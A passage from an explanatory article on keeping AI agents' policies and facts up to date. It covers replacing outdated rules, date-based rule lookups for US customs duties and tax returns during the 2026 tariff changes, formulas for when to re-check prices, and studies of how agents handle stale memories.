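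Pass rates fell most when Devanathan and colleagues removed part of a current rule. Deleting decisive clauses from two Redwood rules lowered pass rates by a median of 15 points. One of the clauses named the team that handles exports of audit logs. Without it, the agent should have left the team unchanged or handed the ticket to a person. Instead, 57 of 70 attempts ended with the ticket assigned to a team called Eng Platform, and only 8 passed.

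Devanathan and colleagues report that only a retired note, marked as no longer applicable, connected that team with the task. When they examined the finished agents more closely, they also identified a contact on an escalation page that at least one builder had turned into a routing rule. All seven builders had written a rule of this kind into their agents, so the error was in place before any customer arrived. In the attempts that passed, the agent succeeded because it put off choosing a team; it had not noticed the gap.

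Deleting an old rule can be risky if nothing replaces it, because the builder or the agent may fill the gap with whatever information is handy. If finance withdraws the $250 hotel limit before it has agreed on a new one, the agent's notes should read: "No hotel limit is in force. Ask finance before booking."

### Finding and closing gaps in a policy

Staff corrections to an agent's answers can show where the written policy is missing or out of date. Masoero (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a system at Amazon that drafts a reply to each support ticket using only the official documentation, then compares the draft with the engineer's actual reply. If the engineer supplied something the documentation lacks, the system records a gap and drafts a correction, which a person must approve.

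Over 43 days, the system handled 499 tickets and found 92 gaps. In 35 cases it answered a ticket again after a correction, and judges preferred the newer answer in 25 of them without knowing which was newer. Drafting a correction took less than five minutes, but most of the 92 gaps were marked as fixed in a single batch at the end of the trial. A company that copies this approach will need people with time to approve corrections, or known gaps will stay open.

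*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon et al., 2026) leaves the policy document alone and revises the agent's reading of it. It defines a policy gap as a situation in which the written policy and the policy the company actually wants disagree on whether to permit an action. In one example, an airline's written policy offers $50 to customers who complain about a delayed flight "and want to change or cancel", but the airline means to compensate eligible customers whether or not they change their plans. An agent that follows the text exactly will refuse a customer who keeps the booking.

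PolicyBank stores its interpretation of company policy as short entries, each covering one use of one tool, such as cancelling an insured booking. An entry sets out when it applies, what the agent must check, who is eligible and what to do. Before deployment, a developer runs test tasks and explains what the agent should have done differently. After each task, a separate model reads the conversation and the explanation, then adds an entry, revises one or changes nothing. The model's instructions allow at most one entry for each use of a tool, so a revision replaces the earlier interpretation.

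Choi and colleagues tested PolicyBank on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and wrote 30 extra tasks around gaps in the two policies. On the extra airline tasks, an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time without PolicyBank and 74% with it, compared with 90% when people wrote the clarifications. With Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 30% to 72%. Success on the original airline tasks also rose slightly, so the revisions did not interfere with ordinary work. Consistency was weaker, with the Gemini 3 Pro agent succeeding in all four attempts on 48% of airline tasks, compared with 87% with the human clarifications.

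The explanations accounted for much of the gain. When developers reported only whether the agent had passed or failed, the 74% fell to 31%, presumably because a bare "fail" doesn't identify the faulty clause. Even a good explanation could lead to an overcorrection. The written policy let insured customers cancel only for health or weather reasons, although the airline wanted to accept other unforeseen circumstances. After a correction, the agent became too lenient and approved a cancellation for a customer who had chosen not to travel. A later task exposed the mistake, and the model narrowed the entry.

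PolicyBank has not been tested on policies that change on a given date. Its extra tasks came immediately after the task that had exposed the same gap, which is easier than remembering a correction months later. The policy it was meant to learn came from benchmark answers that contradict the written rules, and other users of τ-bench treat those answers as errors to fix. In a company, a tester who missed the 1 March announcement could likewise tell the agent that a $240 room is fine, and PolicyBank might store this as a clarification. It would be safer to treat each revised entry as a proposal and have the policy's owner correct the source of record first.

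### A procedure for updating a policy

The following steps draw on these results, although no experiment has tested them as a set.

1. **Name an owner.** One person in finance is responsible for the hotel limit, decides which document is its source of record, and approves the wording that the agent will read.
2. **Record the effective date and what it applies to.** "$200 a night" is not enough, because the agent also needs to know that the limit covers bookings made from 1 March. If finance announces the change on 20 February, the note should give both limits with their dates until the new one takes effect.
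3. **Replace the old rule in place.** The owner or builder searches for "$250" in every prompt, note, index and file that the agent can read, and updates each one. The old policy goes into an archive outside the agent's normal search, where an auditor can still find it. If no new rule replaces the old one, the note says that none is in force.
4. **Run a regression test.** This is a fixed set of cases that the agent must still handle correctly after the change. For the hotel limit, the set would include a $200 room, a $201 room, a draft that proposes $220 and a few bookings under rules that did not change.

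The test should include the unchanged rules because updates often break things that used to work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had coding agents make a series of changes to the same software. Breaking existing behaviour was the most common first failure for every model, accounting for 37% to 55% of first failures. In most of these cases, the agent broke something it had built earlier in the series. Editing a policy note is simpler than changing software, but a builder that rewrites a whole page to change one figure can similarly lose a nearby exception.

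*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends repeating the test when the model, the prompts or the search method changes, as well as after any major update to the documents. The test should also run under the same limits as the live agent. When Redwood Inference introduced a cap on prompt length, the builders running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 tested their updates without the cap, and their agents then failed because their prompts were too long. The Claude Sonnet 5.5 builder tested with the cap, and its agent resolved nearly every ticket at that stage.

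## Finding the version of a rule that applies to a filing

A customs declaration or tax return usually concerns something that has already happened, and the rule that applies is the one in force at that time, such as the day the goods entered the country or the year in which someone earned the income. Expense claims work the same way. After a company lowers its hotel limit from $250 to $200, an agent that only makes new bookings no longer needs the old limit, but an agent that handles filings does. If it always used the newest rule, it would wrongly reject a March claim for a $240 room booked in February, before the change.

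### Three dates for one rule

Every version of a rule has an effective date, when it starts to apply, and a publication date, when the authority makes the text public. It also matters when that version reaches the documents or database an agent works from.

Rules are often published before they take effect. President Trump signed an executive order on import duties on 31 July 2025. The Federal Register published it on 6 August as *Further Modifying the Reciprocal Tariff Rates* (2025), and the new rates applied from 7 August. An agent that applied them on 6 August would have been a day early. Under the U.S. Code's *Effective date of rates of duty*, most customs rulings that raise an established rate cannot take effect until 30 days after publication.

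A rule can also take effect before anyone publishes it. Two changes in *Technical Corrections to Section 232 Duties* (2026), a notice from US Customs and Border Protection, applied retroactively to goods entered from 6 April. One set the additional duty at 0% for certain products that contain no aluminum, steel or copper. An agent that filed for such a product on 10 April could not have known about the correction.

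An agent may not learn of a rule until after it takes effect. Thomson Reuters sells software for preparing customs filings. On 23 February 2026, the day before a new import duty began, the company told customers in *Impact of CSMS 67834313* (2026) that it knew about the duty but could not add it until US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) issued filing instructions. CBP had issued them by the next day, but the company was still preparing its update. Until the update arrived, an agent relying on that software would have had no record of a duty already in force, unless the customer had entered it by hand.

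### A lookup that takes the date of the case

A company can handle old and new cases together by storing every version of a rule with a start date and an end date. The version that applies to a case dated *d* is the one for which start ≤ *d* < end. The agent sends *d* to a lookup tool, which returns only that version, so the old versions can stay out of the agent's ordinary search.

The company also has to record which date determines the version that applies. The hotel limit depends on the booking date, so a lookup by stay date would return the wrong version for an April stay booked on 25 February.

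TariffsAPI's *The Section 122 reciprocal surcharge ends July 24* (2026) describes a commercial service that looks up US import duties by date. The customer sets the "as_of" field to the date of entry. For a product subject to the 10% Section 122 surcharge, the service returns a rate that includes the surcharge for 23 July 2026 and a rate without it for 24 July. If the field is empty, the service uses the current date. The company warns against hard-coding a date, because the lookup will then keep returning the rate for that day.

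Defaulting to today's date is convenient for a shopper but risky for an agent preparing last week's filings. It is safer to require a date and reject any request without one.

### The tariff change of 24 February 2026

In 2025 Trump imposed duties on goods from most countries under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The Supreme Court ruled on Friday, 20 February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs. That evening, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026), Trump signed an order to end the IEEPA duties. He also signed a proclamation imposing a temporary 10% duty under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974.

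Both changes took effect the following Tuesday. CBP's *Ending Collection of International Emergency Economic Powers Act Duties* (2026) ended the old duties for goods entered from 12:00 a.m. on 24 February. The new duty began at 12:01 a.m., according to CBP's *Imposing Temporary Section 122 Duties* (2026). A database that copied both times would have no rule for the minute between them, so storing the date makes more sense for most filings.

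Suppose an importer brings in two shipments from Vietnam, each worth $100,000. Both arrive by air and qualify for no exemption. One enters on 23 February and the other on 24 February. The IEEPA rate for Vietnam was 20%, according to EY (2025), which takes it from the annex to the July 2025 order. Leaving out the ordinary duty, which is the same on both days, the importer owes:

- 23 February: $100,000 × 20% = $20,000
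- 24 February: $100,000 × 10% = $10,000

An agent prepares the duty calculations for both shipments on 25 February. Under the U.S. Code, the rate is the one in force at the time of entry, even if payment comes later. The table shows the results of four ways to choose a rule.

| Rule the agent uses | Entered 23 February | Entered 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| The one in force on the date of entry | $20,000 | $10,000 |
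| The old rule for both | $20,000 | $20,000 (overpays $10,000) |
| The newest legal rule for both | $10,000 (underpays $10,000) | $10,000 |
| The newest announcement for both | $15,000 (underpays $5,000) | $15,000 (overpays $5,000) |

The last row is there because Trump announced on social media that the new rate would be 15%. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported 15% as the new tariff's rate. Thomson Reuters (2026) noted that no legal text had confirmed the increase, and CBP's filing instructions set the rate at 10%. An agent that ranks sources by date alone could easily prefer the announcement. It would then get both entries wrong, although its total of $30,000 would be correct by coincidence.

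The result would be different again if the goods had come by sea. The Section 122 duty did not apply to goods loaded onto a ship and on their way before 24 February, provided they entered before 28 February. A voyage from Vietnam takes weeks, so almost any sea shipment entered on 24 February would have qualified and owed neither that duty nor the IEEPA duty, which had ended. For goods sent by sea, the agent needs the loading date as well as the entry date.

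### Which date counts as the date of entry

Even the date of entry has to be worked out, because the eCFR's *Time of entry*, part of the online federal regulations, defines it differently for different kinds of filing. When an importer files the entry documents first and the duty calculation later, the time of entry is normally when a customs officer releases the goods, but the importer can ask on the form to use the time of filing instead if the goods have already arrived.

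Suppose one of the Vietnamese shipments lands on 23 February, the importer files at 9 p.m., and an officer releases the goods at 9 a.m. the next day. By default, the goods enter on 24 February and the duty is $10,000. If the importer asked for the filing time to be used as the time of entry, they enter on 23 February and the duty is $20,000. An agent that takes the date from the airline's arrival notice is fairly likely to choose the wrong version of the rule.

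Foreign-trade zones complicate this further. These are sites inside the United States where companies can store or process imported goods before paying duty. CBP's instructions fixed the Section 122 rate for most goods on the day they were admitted to a zone, even if they entered the US market months later. Thomson Reuters reported in its *consolidated guidance for CSMS 67834313 and CSMS 67844987* (2026) that CBP was also still requiring the old IEEPA duties on zone goods whose rate had been fixed before 24 February. The company followed this practice because CBP had not yet issued explicit guidance. A later release, described in Thomson Reuters' *US Foreign-Trade Zone (FTZ) Management and US Automated Broker Interface (ABI)*, removed IEEPA duties from zone filings automatically.

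The date that determines which version applies to a filing is part of the rule, so a usable record for a duty includes the rate, the start and end dates, the event that fixes the rate, and any exemptions with their own dates.

### What the customs system can catch

Importers file through CBP's Automated Commercial Environment (ACE), where each duty has its own code. CBP made every IEEPA code inactive as of 24 February, so an agent that used the old Vietnam code for goods entered that day would be filing an invalid code.

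Applying the new rule to an earlier entry could also get the entry rejected. Thomson Reuters saw ACE reject some entries that did not include IEEPA duties properly, and concluded that entries dated up to 23 February still needed them. A check that compares an entry's code with its date can therefore catch agents that keep using the old rule as well as agents that always use the newest one.

Checking the amount would be less reliable than checking the code, because the total can be the same under both rules even when the correct code is different. According to CBP's *Reciprocal Tariff Updates Effective August 7, 2025* (2025), a product from the European Union with an ordinary duty below 15% was charged 15% in total under the IEEPA rules. If its ordinary duty was 5%, it was charged 5% plus 10% under Section 122, which is also 15%.

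A valid code can also be wrong for the shipment. If an agent files the standard Section 122 code for goods that were at sea before 24 February, the importer pays $10,000 it does not owe. The code is active and the rate matches it, but neither shows when the ship was loaded. An incorrect entry date can cause the same problem, since the agent will pick a code that fits that date.

Automatic conversion can introduce such errors in bulk. Thomson Reuters offered to end its customers' IEEPA rules on 23 February and copy them into Section 122 rules. Where the correct new code was uncertain, the software used the standard 10% code, and the company told customers to review every new rule. The software created new rules only where an active IEEPA rule existed, so a product that had been exempt from the old duties but owed the new one could end up with no rule.

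ACE also checks only what importers file. If an agent uses last month's duty rate to compare suppliers or quote a price to a customer, the mistake may go unnoticed until the goods arrive.

### What happened when Section 122 ran out

Section 122 allows duties for 150 days unless Congress extends them, so the filing instructions had an end date of 24 July from the start. The replacement came with much less notice. On 16 July, Wiseman (2026) reported in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* that Congress was unlikely to extend the duties and that trade lawyers expected the administration to replace them in time.

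On 23 July, a day before the deadline, the US Trade Representative announced duties on goods from 60 economies under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The duties began the next day. CBP's *Section 301 Forced Labor Import Duties* (2026) sets most of the rates at 10% or 12.5%. The 60 economies account for about 99.4% of US imports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs on Imports* (2026).

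The rate for Vietnam is 12.5%, so the duty on another $100,000 air shipment entered on 24 July was $12,500. An agent that had ended the 10% duty but not received the new one would have found no additional duty and underpaid by $12,500. An agent that kept charging 10% after the end date would have underpaid by only $2,500. The system should still store end dates, but an empty result can mean either that no duty applies or that nobody has loaded the next one. The lookup should return 0% only if someone has recorded a 0% rate. If it finds no recorded rate, it should return "no rule found" and stop the filing.

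The direction of the change also depended on the country. In TariffsAPI's example of ceramic tableware, the total duty on goods from Serbia, which is not among the 60 economies, fell from 19.8% to 9.8%. The total duty on goods from Brazil rose from 44.8% to 47.3%, because the 10% duty ended and a new 12.5% duty began. An agent that used only the information that the 10% tariff was ending would have predicted that both totals would fall.

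### Tax returns and tax years

The rules that apply to an income tax return are normally those for the tax year it covers. Americans who filed in April 2026 were reporting 2025 income, so they needed the 2025 rules even though the 2026 rules already applied to their current pay. Someone correcting a 2023 return needs the 2023 rules.

Caroline Bruckner, a tax professor at American University, points out in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* that the IRS website must hold information that was true in 2020 as well as in 2025. A model can take a deduction from an older page and present it as current. The problem was worse than usual for 2025 returns because the "One Big Beautiful Bill" Act, passed in July 2025, changed many tax breaks. Restricting an agent to official pages does not prevent this error if the agent cannot tell which year each page covers.

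Sometimes the tax year alone doesn't identify which version of a rule applies. The federal credit for new electric cars ended for cars acquired after 30 September 2025. Two people who bought the same model that year, one in August and one in October, could file on the same day and be entitled to different amounts.

Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, tested leading AI models before the 2026 filing season. Keela Robison, a vice president there, told Money (2026) that the models mixed up tax years and deadlines and got newly created benefits wrong. They also made calculation errors even when they had been trained on the relevant tax code. Intuit sells a competing product and gave Money no error rates, so its account is better evidence of the kinds of errors than of how often they occur.

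Woock, in *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, reports a small test by the personal finance site NerdWallet. Three people put the same seven questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity, producing 63 transcripts. The chatbots gave almost perfect answers to three questions from an official quiz for tax professionals. They made more mistakes on the four open-ended questions, and these mistakes had different causes:

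- Some answers offered a credit for a new Tesla that was no longer available. This is probably an outdated rule.
- Some said that none of a worker's $10,000 in overtime pay was deductible. The deduction was new, so the chatbots may have been using the earlier law.
- Some gave a standard deduction that was wrong by nearly $3,000. The figure could have come from an earlier year or been invented, and Woock does not report what it was.
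- Several told the user to file in the wrong state. That has nothing to do with the age of the rules.

Recent changes may not have caused the gap between the quiz and the open questions. Open questions also require a chatbot to ask about the person's circumstances, and NerdWallet's testers withheld details unless asked. The testers used the default version of each chatbot, and newer or more powerful models may do better.

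A dated lookup would help with the first two errors on the list. It would not fix arithmetic errors or stop a model from misreading a current rule. According to CBS News, for example, a tax form headed "No tax on overtime" could lead a model to conclude that all overtime pay is tax-free. As with the hotel limit, a developer can tell these causes apart by rerunning the case with only the correct year's rule in the context.

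Tax companies don't have a language model do the calculations. At TurboTax, human experts write the calculations that the product runs. The tax company april uses an AI tool to help translate tax law into ordinary software, which gives the same answer every time. An agent can similarly find out the tax year and the facts of the case, then pass them to a program that selects the rule and does the calculation.

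### Rules that courts strike down afterwards

The $20,000 duty on the 23 February shipment was the right amount to file at the time, but a court order changed the amount owed nine days later. CBP's *Consolidated Administration and Processing of Entries (CAPE) for IEEPA Refunds* (2026) says that on 4 March the US Court of International Trade ordered CBP to work out the final duty on affected entries "without regard to the IEEPA duties". The order affected many other correct filings. EY's *US Customs and Border Protection outlines potential refund and liquidation mechanics* (2026) reports that more than 330,000 importers had made over 53 million entries with these duties.

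A lookup therefore needs a second date to deal with old filings: the day on which someone is asking. Database designers call a record with both dates bitemporal. For the two Vietnamese shipments it would return these additional duties:

| Asked on | Entered 23 February | Entered 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2026 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 March 2026 | $0, under the court's order | $10,000 |

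The first row gives the rate for judging the agent's original filing, and the latest row gives the rate for working out what the importer owes or can reclaim. A company that overwrites the 20% rate with zero loses the evidence that the agent had acted correctly.

The second row may change again, so the record should show that the order is under appeal. In November 2026 the government was still arguing that the court could not order refunds for every importer, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*.

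CBP kept collecting IEEPA duties for more than three days after the Supreme Court's ruling, so it would not have been safer for the agent to act on the ruling immediately. An agent that left the duties off an entry on 21 February would have been right about the law's eventual effect but would not have met CBP's requirements at the time. The importer and its lawyers should decide whether to pay and seek a refund or to contest the duty.

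In May 2026 the trade court held that the Section 122 duties were invalid too, but Cooley's *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending* (2026) explains that the order protected only the importers who had sued. On 11 June an appeals court let collection continue during the appeal, according to GHY's *U.S. Can Keep Collecting 10% Tariffs for Now; Appeals Court Allows*. Other importers had to keep paying throughout, so an agent that treated a headline about the May ruling as the end of the duty would have underpaid on every entry it filed for them until late July.

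### Official sources for the law on a given date

Several official sites let a person or an agent read the law as it stood on an earlier date:

- **US federal regulations:** the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) lets readers choose a date, going back to 2017. Each page, such as the eCFR's *Applicable rates of duty*, shows how recent the text is. The site also states that it is not an official legal edition.
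- **US import duties:** the US International Trade Commission keeps past editions of the tariff schedule, and CBP's notices explain how to file under each change.
- **US income tax:** the Internal Revenue Service keeps forms and instructions for earlier years.
- **UK and EU law:** legislation.gov.uk and EUR-Lex publish dated versions of many laws with later amendments included.

The Federal Register is the official source for the original wording of a US order or regulation. It publishes each change separately, so a reader has to combine them. Its plain-text version of the July 2025 tariff order also has image placeholders instead of the 26 pages of annexes, which include the country rates. An agent reading that version would find the date Vietnam's new rate began, but not the rate.

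A dated edition also cannot include later court decisions. The tariff schedule for 23 February 2026 still contains the IEEPA duties, so an agent reviewing an old filing has to look separately for later rulings.

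## Deciding when to check again

An agent may find the right price or rule but not act on it until minutes or days later. It can check the source of record again before acting, but each check takes time and may cost money. A short calculation gives a reasonable interval between price checks. Laws and company policies need a different approach because they change on set dates.

### A rule for prices

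Suppose an agent reads an airfare that changes every 12 hours on average, and that a change is equally likely at any moment. Let *r* be the average number of changes per hour, here 1/12. In a short interval of *s* hours, the chance of a change is about *rs*, so the chance that the fare stays the same is about 1 − *rs*. To stay the same for *t* hours, the fare has to get through *t*/*s* such intervals, and the chance of that is 1 − *rs* raised to the power *t*/*s*. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e⁻ʳᵗ. The chance that the fare has changed after *t* hours is therefore:

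*P*(*t*) = 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ

If a fare lasts 12 hours on average, the chance that it has changed is 8% after one hour. After 12 hours the chance is only 63%, because some fares last much longer than the average.

Now let *L* be the loss if the agent acts on a fare that has changed, and *c* the cost of a check. Relying on the old reading loses *P*(*t*) × *L* on average, so the agent should re-check when:

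(1 − e⁻ʳᵗ) × *L* > *c*

Solving for *t* gives the longest time the agent should rely on one reading:

*t*\* = −ln(1 − *c*/*L*) / *r*

When *c* is much smaller than *L*, this is close to *c*/(*rL*). If *c* is equal to or greater than *L*, checking is never worthwhile.

Two cases show how much the loss matters. In both, a check costs $0.02.

- **A booking that could lose $90.** Here *c*/*L* is 0.00022, and *t*\* is about 10 seconds.
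- **An answer whose error costs $0.50.** An employee only wants to know roughly what the flight costs, and a wrong figure wastes a little time. Here *c*/*L* is 0.04, and *t*\* is about 29 minutes.

Few agents can compare flights and book one within 10 seconds of reading the fare, so for bookings the rule means rereading the fare immediately before every commit step. The exact interval matters more when an agent is answering questions or planning.

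A check can also come too early. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) uses the same constant-rate model and splits the age of a reading into the time from the check to the decision and the time from the decision to the action. Checking just before the decision removes only the first part. If an employee takes an hour to approve the flight, there is still an 8% chance that the fare has changed by then, and the average loss is $7.20. The agent should therefore check after the approval. If the booking then takes five seconds, the remaining average loss is about one cent, and only a check by the airline's own system can remove it.

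### What the rule assumes

The rule works only if the fare changes at a known, steady rate. A company can estimate the rate by logging the fare, and 14 changes in a week would give the average of 12 hours between changes used here. But if most changes happen during office hours, the agent should check more often then and less often at night. The company also has to log the fare frequently, or it will miss a fare that rises and falls again between readings.

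The rule assumes that every change causes the full loss, although many changes are harmless. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, had a language model judge 396 cases in which a web page had changed. Only 34.3% of the changes affected the answer to the question. If only a third of fare changes caused a loss, the two intervals would grow to about 29 seconds and 92 minutes.

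A check may also disrupt the task, which adds to the check's cost. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) measured the effect of an agent refreshing its information partway through a task. When the information was still current and the agent would otherwise have succeeded, an immediate refresh lowered the success rate by 6.5 percentage points. When the information was two steps out of date, a refresh raised the success rate by 7.5 points, though the uncertainty range for that estimate included zero. If one check in 100 spoils a task that costs $2 to redo, the total cost of a check is $0.04, and the intervals between checks roughly double, to 19 seconds and one hour.

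A re-check must read the source of record without changing anything. *ToolCaching* (2026) points out that some tool calls send messages or carry out transactions, so repeating a call is not always a safe way to refresh its result. To find out whether a booking went through, an agent should look it up rather than submit it again.

### Why the rule fails for laws and policies

The company in the Denver example lowered its hotel limit from $250 to $200 on 1 March. If it changes the limit once a year on average, *r* is 1/8,760 per hour. The three-night booking was $120 over the limit in total, and a check costs $0.02. By the formula, the agent can rely on one reading for about 88 minutes.

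If the agent reads the policy at 11 p.m. on 28 February, it can keep using the $250 limit until almost 12:30 a.m., so a booking at 12:10 a.m. would break the new rule. During the rest of the year, an agent that follows the formula around the clock makes about 16 checks a day and finds nothing. The formula spreads the risk evenly over the year, but the policy is very unlikely to change before midnight at the end of 28 February, when it is certain to change.

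An agent whose notes already give both limits with their effective dates needs no check at midnight.

The agent still has to find out about new announcements, and some come shortly before they take effect. The US government, for example, announced the replacement for the Section 122 import duties only a day before it took effect. The agent therefore has to check for new rules more often than the shortest notice the authority gives. An agent that checks at 9 a.m. each day will learn too late about a rule that is announced at 10 a.m. and takes effect at midnight.

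### How well agents judge the passing of time

Many agents have no such rule, so the model decides whether to call a tool again. Cheng and colleagues, who found that agents tend to act as if nothing has changed between messages, tested this decision with TicToc, a collection of 1,864 conversations. Its 76 scenarios include looking up a company policy, booking a flight and following a live auction. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up, and the user then asks a question that depends on the result.

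Cheng and colleagues used three versions of each conversation, which differ only in how much time passes before the last question. For flights and hotel rates, the gaps average three minutes, three hours and three days. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer from the information it already had. The final set contains the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

They scored each model on the average of two shares:

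- the share of cases needing a tool call in which the model made one
- the share of cases not needing a call in which the model answered directly

A model that always calls a tool gets 100% on the cases where it should call one and 0% on the cases where it shouldn't, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. When every message included the date and time, no model scored more than 65%.

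Adding the elapsed time to each message, such as "2 minutes passed", raised the scores of only a few models, by at most 4 points, so difficulty subtracting one time from another does not fully explain the models' mistakes. When messages had timestamps, most models called tools more often, whether or not a call was needed. They also made more calls in longer conversations even when a similar amount of time had passed, which suggests that they treated the number of messages as a rough measure of time.

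A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Cheng and colleagues then wrote a longer prompt with worked examples. In one, a sensor finds that a plant's soil is wet, and there is no need to measure again five minutes later, but there is after four days. This prompt helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably and did little for most other models.

Further training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used 50 of the scenarios to train five small open models to prefer the response that people had chosen. All five improved by a large margin on the other 26 scenarios, which they had not seen in training. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the study dates from October 2025, so newer and larger models may need less help.

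Even a perfect score would not make an agent safe to use for bookings. People were instructed to consider how much time had passed and how quickly the information changes, but not what a mistake would cost. Training on their judgements gives a model no basis for treating a $90 booking differently from a 50-cent answer. TicToc also classes regulations and company policies as slow to change, with time gaps that average three minutes, three days and three months. Regulations and policies do change slowly on average, but a hotel limit checked three minutes earlier can be wrong at 12:01 a.m. on 1 March.

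### Knowing the date and using it

An agent can check the clock and still give outdated advice. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations that a user resumes after a scheduled event has passed. In one, the user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the agent's notes include instructions to fast beforehand. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. A good answer neither tells the user to fast nor assumes that the check-up took place.

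The researchers collected 940 responses from five models, all in Chinese, and had another language model grade them. After the event had passed, the four models with visible reasoning called the clock tool to check the date in 105 of 112 responses. Yet in 42 of the 92 such responses with a clear grade, the agent still treated the event as upcoming.

Across several versions of the test, the models noted in 342 of 346 reasoning traces that the date had passed. In 116 of those 342 cases, they still treated the event as upcoming in their final answer. The rate of this error varied widely between models. Among responses that followed a clock call, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in 20 of 24, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 21.

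Su and colleagues then gave the models more help. They compared each version with matching responses in which the agent had to look up the date for itself:

| Help given | Event treated as upcoming without the help | With the help |
|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| Result of a clock call supplied in advance | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Statement that the event date had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

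The last version worked because ordinary software had already compared the dates. This helps to explain why elapsed times helped so little in TicToc. A model told "two minutes passed" still has to decide whether two minutes matters for this fact, which it doesn't have to do when told "the event date has passed". For the hotel booking, a developer should tell the agent "The $250 limit ended on 1 March; use $200" instead of giving it two dates to compare.

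However, the software should pass on only established facts. When it notified the models that the date had passed, 102 of 189 responses used wording associated with a completed event, although nothing in the conversation showed whether the user had attended. That count includes some hedged responses, so it overstates the number of unsupported assumptions.

### Choosing what to check

An agent may depend on more facts than it can check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how agents choose which ones to check. An agent at a fictional software company inherits six one-line memories from earlier work, each linked to the record it came from. It may look up two of those records before choosing among five responses to a competitor.

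One of the agent's memories is a warning not to repeat a discount because it brought in customers who later failed to renew. According to a newer record, the warning no longer applies because the drop in renewals was an error in the analysis and the company now approves discounts in response to price competition. If the agent looks up the source of that memory, it also receives the newer record.

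Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI looked up the discount record in only about one episode in five, whereas choosing two records at random would have included it in one in three. As a result, the models followed the outdated warning in 77% of episodes in the first run and 75% in a second run with new wording. In another scenario, they followed an outdated warning about a supplier in 75% of episodes.

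The warning seems to have discouraged checking. When Nakayashiki replaced it with neutral text, agents looked up the same memory about two-thirds of the time. In earlier work he had found that agents mostly check the memories that support a plan they already favour. In the new study, for example, an agent that was planning to message users inside the product looked up the records on messaging and on helping new users get started, but accepted the warning about discounts without checking it.

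Agents that found the newer record almost always acted on it. In the first run, all 32 that looked it up made the decision it supported, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not. The errors came from choosing what to check, not from misreading the correction.

Nakayashiki measured how much this choice mattered by moving one of the two checks to the discount record, regardless of what the agent had asked for. The table shows how many decisions followed the current record.

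| Test | Agent chose both checks | One check moved to the right record |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Run with new wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Supplier scenario, corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The supplier scenario needed correcting because the original gave the agent three days to replace a supplier when the switch would take six weeks, and some agents sensibly refused. Even in the original version, moving the check raised the number of correct decisions from 38 to 130 out of 150.

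In a further run, agents that received the discount record made 145 correct decisions out of 150, compared with 35 for agents that received an unrelated record and 24 for agents that chose their own checks. Receiving an extra record therefore does not explain the improvement. When the warning was still valid, moving the check made almost no difference.

The forced check is useful only as a diagnostic, because it requires somebody to know already which memory is outdated, and a company with that knowledge would simply correct the memory. The check separates two possible causes of the error. If agents had kept following the warning after seeing the newer record, developers would need to improve how agents handle corrections. Since the agents nearly always accepted the newer record, developers should work on what agents choose to look up.

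One solution is to allow more checks. Agents looked up the discount record in 5% of episodes when allowed one check, 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four. Four checks are practical in a store of six memories, but an agent with hundreds of memories cannot look up two-thirds of them.

A bare freshness label did not help. Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source record to every memory, and three of the six memories had a newer record. The share of episodes in which agents looked up the discount record fell from 19% to 15%, which could be chance. Many agents instead looked up another memory whose record had changed without affecting its advice. The label did not show which changes mattered. Agents also read in the prompt that the archive would return the original record, which may have weakened the label's effect.

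A one-sentence rule telling agents to prefer checking memories that "state a limit or prohibition on one of the candidate directions" worked much better. Three of the six memories in this test stated a limit, and only the discount warning was outdated. With two checks, agents looked up the discount record in almost every episode, and correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A similar rule to prefer the oldest memories made no difference when agents had one check.

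The rule directs agents to limits in general, whether or not they are outdated. With a single check, agents chose the right record in 44% of episodes, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three limits. Individual models ranged from 12% to 96%. In a memory store with 50 limits, an agent could follow the rule and spend both checks on limits that still apply.

The hotel case also differs because the agent relies on an old permission, a note that hotels up to $250 are fine, and overspends. Nakayashiki's agents missed an opportunity because they followed an old prohibition. Agents may be more likely to check the hotel note because it supports the booking they plan to make, but these experiments did not test that. For bookings and payments, a developer could extend the rule to any memory that permits or forbids the planned action.

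### Leaving it to the model or fixing it in code

Instead of relying on the model's judgement, developers can schedule the checks in ordinary software, with a different schedule for each type of fact. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested such a schedule on 180 questions about a simulated company's software licences. The system answered mostly from stored copies of the company's data. A freshness error was an answer that was wrong when given but would have been right when the system last copied the data. The table shows the errors 28 days after the system first copied the data.

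| Type of fact | Refreshed every | Errors with the schedule | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user is active | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
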